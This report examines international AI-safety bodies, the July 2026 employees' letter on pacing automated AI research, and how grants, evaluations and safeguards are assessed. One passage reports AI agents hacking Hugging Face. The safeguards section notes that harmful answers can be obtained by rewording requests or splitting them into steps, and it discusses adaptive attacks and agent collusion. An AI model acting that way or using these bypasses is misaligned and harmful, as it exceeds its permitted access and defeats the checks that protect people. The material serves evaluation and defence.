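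Another reason to centralise is to avoid duplication. The GPAI merger shows that centralising can make sense for secretariats and meetings, but it makes less sense for safety tests. In the Network's first exercise, the institutes found a problem with their settings only because their maths scores differed. If a single laboratory had run the test, it would have published one score, and nobody would have known to look for the problem.

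One reason to have several bodies is that some of their jobs conflict. The AI Office needs to keep its tests secret, while researchers need to publish their methods. Companies may also share less with a research partner that can fine them. One organisation could put these jobs in separate departments, but everyone would have to trust it to keep them separate.

Advocates of having several bodies can also argue that several are harder to shut down than one. Britain, for example, launched the Alignment Project a few months after the United States closed USAID. But survival also depends on how a body is funded. The Alignment Project's second round disappeared, and no other fund replaced it. A central body with a seven-year budget like the EU's might be safer than several that rely on voluntary pledges.

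The strongest argument for having several bodies is political. A central body would need to include the United States, where many of the leading companies are based, and probably China. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* identifies the lack of American support as a major obstacle to turning international statements into action. American officials have said they support cooperation among like-minded countries, which suggests that smaller groups are more realistic for now.

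Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* builds on this idea. This private call for proposals, worth about $10 million, closed on 23 October 2026. The foundation expects the United States or China to build the most powerful systems, but it thinks countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada could serve as independent evaluators and as neutral parties to verify agreements. These countries already have several capable testing institutes between them, but it is much less certain that a superpower would let them inspect its companies.

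Several bodies will probably also fund a wider range of ideas than one would, which matters when nobody knows which alignment method will work. That benefit shrinks if the same few experts advise all of them. Overall, the evidence favours sharing expensive facilities, datasets and administration while letting several institutions choose grants and run tests. Verification is the best candidate for stronger central control, because rivals can't be expected to trust each other's claims. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic and OpenAI have called for an international watchdog for AI.

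### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted governments to have the option of slowing development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

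More than 1,100 people had signed the open letter at its launch, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 1,224 a day later and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Many signatories were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and their support is more significant than the total. The signatories were not a representative sample. An early count using staff numbers from LinkedIn found that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory.

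The employees argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get 8 points if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets 2. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 4. If each could verify that the other had slowed down, they could agree to slow down together and get 8.

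OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, so a frightened company may slow down without an agreement. But a short pause after an accident is easier than a long one that gives up a lead. Companies that arrange a joint slowdown privately might also break competition law, a problem raised by Geoff Penington, one of the signatories from OpenAI. That legal risk is a good reason to involve governments.

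Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that the letter played down the danger. Zvi defended the ambiguity because it allowed people with different fears to sign. The drawback is that the letter doesn't specify which tools governments should build or who should build them.

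The Singapore Consensus is more specific. It recommends ways to measure how far companies have automated their research, and secure systems that would alert outside authorities when a company's internal use of AI crosses a legal threshold. It also recommends research on hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a promise without revealing trade secrets. Chips might, for instance, record how much computing a training run used, so that an inspector could check the record against an agreed limit without seeing the model.

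No existing body could take on the whole job. The Network is best placed to work on measurement, since its members include the United States and already test AI agents together, but it has no grant budget and no Chinese member. The Alignment Project could pay researchers to develop verification tools if it opened another funding round. GPAI could help governments agree on definitions, though it would need every member's consent to publish them officially. The AI Office can demand information from companies under the AI Act, but only within the scope of EU law.

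The UN includes both the United States and China, but the US government has firmly resisted giving it a role in governing AI. Dean Ball, a signatory from OpenAI, suggested starting with an agreement between the two countries alone. That would avoid the slow process of reaching global consensus, but they would still need a way to check on each other that both trusted.

The Network could begin without a new treaty. In a fourth joint exercise, its members could measure how much of an AI research project an agent can complete without help, and agree on how to report the result. Checking that companies had slowed down would require inspectors or special chips in several countries, and none of these bodies has a mandate to provide them.

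## How the outputs are assessed

Governments need to know how well these bodies do their present jobs before giving any of them a bigger one. Most of the evidence about a grant's effects comes from the organisation that received the money, government evaluators or other scientists. They address different questions, and little of their evidence is about risk.

### What CEIMIA counts

CEIMIA, GPAI's centre in Montreal, set itself five objectives in 2021: to run applied projects, promote Canadian expertise, develop new ways to collaborate and raise money, include poorer countries, and build its own reputation. It reports figures for each.

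By March 2025, CEIMIA had counted 87 project outputs since 2021, including 35 in the latest year. Its executive director credits part of that year's progress to 35 "practical tools", apparently the same 35 outputs. The year before, CEIMIA was stricter, classing only 34 of its 50 outputs as applied. The total measures how much CEIMIA produced, but not whether anyone needed it.

CEIMIA's most useful figure is that more than 60 organisations have tested or adopted its results, because it is about users. But the figure combines testing with adoption, so a ministry that tried a data-sharing checklist for one afternoon would count the same as one that changed its rules because of it. CEIMIA could learn much more by asking each organisation whether it still uses the tool after a year and what it does differently.

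CEIMIA's partnership figures are easy to misread. It lists 251 international partners and, separately, 76 in low- and middle-income countries, but elsewhere it gives a total of 327 international partners, which includes the 76. The figures also measure inputs to projects rather than outputs, because CEIMIA defines a partnership as a contribution of money or resources to a project.

Comparisons between years can also mislead. CEIMIA says that 78 per cent of its projects since 2021 had a partner or expert from Canada, and that 86 per cent did in the latest year. Its previous report gave 56 per cent without stating the period. If that figure also covered all projects since 2021, CEIMIA would have had to add about 77 projects to its earlier 28 in one year to reach 78 per cent. It more likely changed the definition or the period.

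Under its reputation objective, CEIMIA lists social media followers and impressions as "impact metrics". Its LinkedIn following grew by 73 per cent in a year to 4,052, and its 347 posts there appeared on people's screens 95,841 times, or about 276 times each. These numbers help a communications team decide what to post, but they do not measure any change in risk.

CEIMIA leaves each project to assess its own direct impact. This is sensible because the success of a privacy tool and a policy guide can't be measured in the same way, but it depends on each project doing the assessment. The published highlights for Weave, the energy database, give the amount of data and the number of countries with users, but no estimate of emissions avoided.

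The accounting firm Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton audited CEIMIA's accounts for the year to March 2025 and concluded that they fairly presented its finances. This kind of audit does not assess whether the projects worked.

### Fundraising as a measure of success

CEIMIA also measures how much additional support its seed funding attracts. The ratio was about 2.04 by March 2025. In its earlier report, CEIMIA said the money it had obtained illustrated its efficiency.

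The ratio of outside contributions to a centre's own spending gives some evidence of a project's quality, because outsiders would probably not contribute to an obviously bad one. But it doesn't measure whether the project makes AI safer. Suppose a centre spends C$100,000 on a plan for an AI conference, and sponsors add C$1 million. It spends another C$100,000 on finding a flaw that lets people remove a model's safeguards, and the developer repairs the flaw without giving the centre anything. The conference has a ratio of 10 and the work on the flaw has a ratio of zero, although only the work on the flaw made a system safer.

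A centre that wants a high ratio also has reason to choose projects that sponsors already like. Much of CEIMIA's additional support paid for work on data governance and climate change, so we could learn little about AI risks from even a much higher ratio. Some sponsors might have paid for similar work anyway, as Singapore probably would have for privacy technology.

The ratio was about 2.2 in the earlier report. Between the two reports, seed funding grew by roughly C$500,000 and scale-up support by a little less, so each new dollar of seed funding had attracted less than a dollar of scale-up support. This needn't be a bad sign, since sponsors usually join after a project has something to show them.

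### Canada's evaluation of its AI strategy

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that leads Canada's AI strategy, also evaluates it. The strategy's second phase provides C$443.8 million from 2021 to 2031 for research, training, standards and commercial use. For the *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), ISED's evaluation branch reviewed documents, research literature and performance data, interviewed 38 people, used five surveys and studied four cases. The cover date of January 2025 is probably a mistake for January 2026, because the evaluation covers the period to the end of March 2025 and ISED's evaluation plan still listed the work as under way in June 2025 (ISED, 2025).

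All 38 interviewees managed the strategy, helped deliver or oversee it, or belonged to a group of its funded researchers and scientific advisers. The evaluators did not interview unsuccessful applicants or outside critics as a separate group. Across the five surveys, 275 of 855 people or organisations replied, about 32 per cent. The response rate ranged from 60 per cent among the strategy's research chairs to 20 per cent among companies that had worked with Amii, the institute in Edmonton.

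A low response rate can distort a survey's results considerably. Suppose 80 per cent of the companies that reply are satisfied, but only 40 per cent of those that don't. With a 20 per cent response rate, the survey would show 80 per cent satisfaction when the true figure is 48 per cent.

The evaluators made 12 findings, most of them favourable. The strategy had helped Canada attract and keep researchers, and its three national institutes had trained between 37,000 and 47,000 people a year. But a project to give AI researchers more computing power ran one to two years late, and coordination between the strategy's parts was mostly informal. Canada also fell to third in a Stanford ranking where it had aimed to come second.

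They recommended better coordination between ISED's AI programmes and clearer procedures and timetables for partners. They also recommended that the department explore dedicated support for CIFAR's international work, in areas such as responsible AI. CIFAR and its partner institutions had been paying for this work out of their own budgets because the need had not been fully anticipated in the strategy.

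The institutes and CIFAR easily exceeded many of their targets, but the targets were low.

| Measure | Target | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Active partnerships | 250 | 314 in 2021–22; 357 in 2023–24 |
| Active research teams | 150 | 175 in 2021–22; 360 in 2023–24 |
| Graduates supervised by the research chairs | 160 | 254 in 2022–23; 310 in 2023–24 |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 550 | 1,164 to 1,402 a year |
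| Projects on AI's effects on society | 2 a year | 14 to 25 a year |

The organisations had already passed the March 2026 target for partnerships in 2021–22, so it cannot show whether another four years of funding made a difference. The growth in research teams is more informative, though it could also reflect the worldwide boom in AI.

Surveys can help check figures that organisations collect about themselves, but only if both measure the same thing. The three institutes reported that between 67 and 100 per cent of their partners had new or improved products, services or processes. The evaluators described their own survey results as more moderate, since 53 per cent of companies had developed a new AI solution. But the survey also found that 28 per cent had improved an existing one. If no company did both, the total was 81 per cent, which is within the institutes' range.

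The strategy's ultimate goals are economic and social benefits and a strong position in research, so the evaluators had no particular reason to measure risk. They credit the strategy with advances in AI safety but give no figure for any reduction in harm. In the survey of companies, 64 per cent reported better skills in developing models after working with an institute, and 22 per cent reported better skills in ethics and governance. Nine per cent of the research chairs said their work had security applications.

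The department also evaluates its own programmes, and its most senior official approves the results. This gives the evaluators good access to people and records, and they still published the delays in the computing project. But an outside evaluator might have asked more often whether the money should have gone elsewhere.

ISED had found similar problems before, when it evaluated its funding to CIFAR (ISED, 2022). CIFAR's performance data, which researchers reported themselves, included double-counting, unusually high values and results from outside the period. The evaluators used external data to check some indicators. They also warned that many interviewees benefited from the programme and might be too positive about it. The same caution applies to CEIMIA's figures, although there is no evidence that CEIMIA made the same mistakes.

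### When evaluators will reach the safety institute

The evaluation of the AI strategy mentions neither the Canadian AI Safety Institute nor CEIMIA. The safety institute opened less than five months before the evaluation period ended, so there was little to examine. The institute's funding for CIFAR's research also belongs to a separate programme for advanced and emerging technology, according to ISED's *2025–26 Departmental Plan*.

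The evaluators came closest to assessing the safety projects in a case study of Catalyst grants, a type of grant that CIFAR also uses for the safety institute. Recipients praised the quick approval and light paperwork. One was working on subjects such as auditing AI systems, and another on detecting gravitational waves. Their praise is modest evidence that this type of grant suits researchers, but it doesn't show how good the safety projects are.

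ISED plans to evaluate the safety institute in the financial year 2029–30. CIFAR's agreement for the institute's research programme ends on 31 March 2029, the day before that year begins. The evaluators will therefore have a complete record of the first grants, but their findings will come too late to improve those grants.

The government decided to expand the institute before the evaluation. Under the national strategy of June 2026, it will invest C$50 million in the institute's capabilities, according to the Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet. This equals the institute's first budget, but the stated purpose suggests that the money is new. Waiting until 2030 would have been a poor idea because the field changes so quickly. A short review after two years and a fuller one later would have suited the decision better.

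Until then, Parliament has to judge the work mostly from lists of projects. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that helps the minister answer members' questions, lists ten Catalyst projects, two longer collaborations and 13 projects with the National Research Council. It also mentions a research agenda on synthetic content that Canada and Australia led for the Network. The projects cover relevant subjects, and one of the collaborations deals with fake evidence in courts. But the number of projects shows only that work has started. A judge would want to know how often the tool from that collaboration labels a genuine recording as fake.

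CEIMIA doesn't appear in the evaluation plan to 2030, probably because its funding is too small. ISED must evaluate its grant programmes at least every five years if they spend an average of C$5 million or more a year. CEIMIA's original funding from Canada and Quebec together was up to C$15 million over five years, or at most C$3 million a year. The rule saves small organisations from expensive reviews, but many small international projects could together receive a large sum without any of them reaching the threshold.

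The department has also chosen to evaluate Canada's participation in Horizon Europe, although its rules don't require it to. The evaluation, planned for 2028–29, could show what Canadian teams won in return for the country's contribution. It will help assess work on AI risks only if the evaluators separate safety projects from the rest.

### How scientists check a safeguard

Scientists can assess whether a method works, which lists of outputs and satisfaction surveys do not show. They usually start with peer review, in which other specialists check a paper for mistakes in the reasoning, missing comparisons and claims that go beyond the results. Reviewers rarely run the experiment again, so even a careful one can miss a fault in the software.

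Replication means repeating the work to see if the result holds. A second team should use a larger sample if the first was small enough for chance to explain the result, and should also try the method on a different model. It would need the first team's code, settings and test questions, and access to the original model, which its developer may have withdrawn.

Much of the Alignment Project's theoretical work needs a different check. A mathematician can confirm that a proof follows from its assumptions without running any model. Someone else then has to find out whether the assumptions describe real systems. If a proof that two AI agents will never collude assumes that they cannot communicate, it is of little use when the company has given them a shared notebook.

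Safeguards also need to be tested against adaptive attackers, who know how a defence works and change their methods to get past it. A test with a fixed list of dangerous requests may make a filter look excellent because nobody is trying anything new. If each rewording of a request has a 2 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better by learning from each failure, though a company may block their accounts first.

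For a test to be useful, the testers should report what the attackers knew, how much time and computing power they had, and how many attempts they made. The testers should also try to find the best attack before reporting a success rate. Otherwise, a system may score well only because the attackers were unskilled or in a hurry.

The second International AI Safety Report, a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in early February 2026, concluded that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations. Harmful answers had become harder to obtain, but people could sometimes still get them by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

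The report also describes how developers can combine several safeguards. If three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three miss the same attacks, 10 per cent still get through. Testers need to attack the whole combination to find out which case is closer to the truth.

The report assesses the science rather than particular funders. It came out about two weeks before the Alignment Project announced its first grants, so it could not cover their results. A later edition could include them, and the funders would make this easier by asking researchers to name their grant in every paper and dataset.

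### From a good detector to less harm

Even a method that passes all these tests may do little good if few people use it. Some of the Canadian safety institute's projects with the National Research Council deal with detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. Suppose such a project produces a detector that catches 90 per cent of synthetic images in the laboratory, and the platforms that adopt it carry 20 per cent of online traffic. If synthetic images are spread across platforms in the same way as other traffic, the detector can catch at most 18 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.2), and attempts to evade it could lower that share further.

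The table follows 10,000 harmful synthetic images through the later steps. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Share that passes | Images left | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People post the images | – | 10,000 | An estimate from random samples on many platforms |
| They post them where the detector is in use | 20% | 2,000 | The share of synthetic images on each platform, not just its share of traffic |
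| The detector would catch them at its laboratory rate | 90% | 1,800 | A test on new images from image generators that the developers didn't use |
| It still catches them after people try to evade it | 50% | 900 | Tests by adaptive attackers, and regular samples of what the platform missed |
| The platform removes or labels them in time | Two-thirds | 600 | Records of what staff did with each warning, and how quickly |
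| The action prevents the harm | 50% | 300 | A comparison of similar users or regions with and without the detector |

The detector in this example prevents harm from 3 per cent of the images. The 90 per cent figure describes the output. The outcome is the platforms' decision to use the detector and act on its warnings, and only the last row measures impact.

A funder could use such a chain to decide what to pay for next. Raising the laboratory rate from 90 to 95 per cent would prevent harm from about 17 more images. Persuading platforms with another 20 per cent of traffic to adopt the existing detector would prevent harm from 300 more, if everything else stayed the same. Expanding adoption is less interesting to a computer scientist, and it may need lawyers and engineers instead of a research grant.

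The calculation wrongly treats all images as equally harmful. A faked recording of a candidate released the night before an election could do more damage than thousands of silly pictures. If the detector is particularly good at finding fake intimate images, preventing 3 per cent of the total could be well worth the money. The testers would have to measure each kind of harm separately and count the genuine photographs the platform removed by mistake.

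Platforms have most of the data for the later rows. A university that asks for it after the grant ends may get nothing, so the funder would do better to agree on access before the work begins. To estimate impact, a platform could introduce the detector in randomly chosen regions first and compare how widely people share known fakes there and elsewhere. This would be more informative than comparing this year with last year, because the image generators also changed between the two years.

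This approach does not work for rare catastrophes. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that an AI system causes a disaster, and a new safeguard halves it. The chance of ten years without a disaster would rise from about 90 per cent to about 95 per cent. A decade without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that the safeguard had worked, even though halving the risk would be an enormous achievement. Evaluators have to rely on the earlier steps in the chain, such as whether developers adopted the safeguard and whether skilled attackers could defeat it.

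### Research that pays off late

Funders of basic research can fairly object that a chain like this suits a finished tool better than a new idea. Nobody can name the platforms that will use a theorem that hasn't been proved yet. ISED's 2022 evaluation cited a science review panel that called basic research "the upstream source of the foundational building blocks" for major innovations.

CIFAR's history supports the argument. It launched one of Canada's first AI research programmes in 1983, but the evaluators say machine learning improved dramatically only in the 10 to 15 years before 2022. An evaluator looking for useful products in 1990 would have found few. Stable funding can also help researchers change direction. The chairs under Canada's AI strategy have five years of flexible support, which interviewees said let them move quickly into new subjects such as AI safety.

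The example is weak evidence of the usual return, though, because people remember the programmes that succeeded and forget those that produced nothing for 30 years. Safety research also has a deadline that most basic research lacks. A proof may be too late if it arrives 25 years after companies have released the systems it was meant to control. Funders therefore need earlier signs of progress, even if these cannot show the final value of the work.

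It is a good sign when a team with no connection to the original researchers gets the same result or builds on it, or when a developer has its own staff test the idea on a real model. Testing is a better sign than praise because it takes up engineers' time. A developer's refusal is harder to interpret, because it may have rejected the idea for commercial reasons.

Theorists can also make testable predictions. For example, the Stanford team with the Alignment Project grant for more predictable training could publish a prediction of how often small models will arrive at each kind of solution, then train several hundred to test it. If the prediction failed, the team and its funders would find out within months and have a strong warning about the method. A success would still leave open whether the method works on large models.

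Negative results deserve credit because they let other teams stop working on a method that fails. Researchers have a reason to leave these results unpublished if only successes are rewarded. Funders could ask for them in the final report and pay for the extra month it takes to write them up properly.

The number of papers is a weak measure because it rises when researchers split one result across three articles. Citations are a little better, but some papers cite a method only to explain why it fails. The number of researchers trained is somewhat useful in a small field, if the funder also checks how many still work on safety a few years later.

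It is also hard to tell which results a grant made possible. In the survey for Canada's AI strategy, 42 per cent of the chairs told ISED that their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. The chairs know their own work best, but they had an interest in renewed funding and could only guess what would have happened without the money.

The Alignment Project could make a better comparison, because 41 of its shortlisted teams received no grant. In 2028, AISI could ask these teams and the 60 winners what they had published, which of their results others had repeated and whether any developer had tried them. The winners would probably look better partly because reviewers had picked the strongest proposals, so the fairest comparison would be between teams that narrowly won a grant and those that narrowly missed one. With so few teams, only a large difference would be convincing. But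 the rejected teams have already described their plans in full applications, and the exercise would require little more than a questionnaire and some careful reading.
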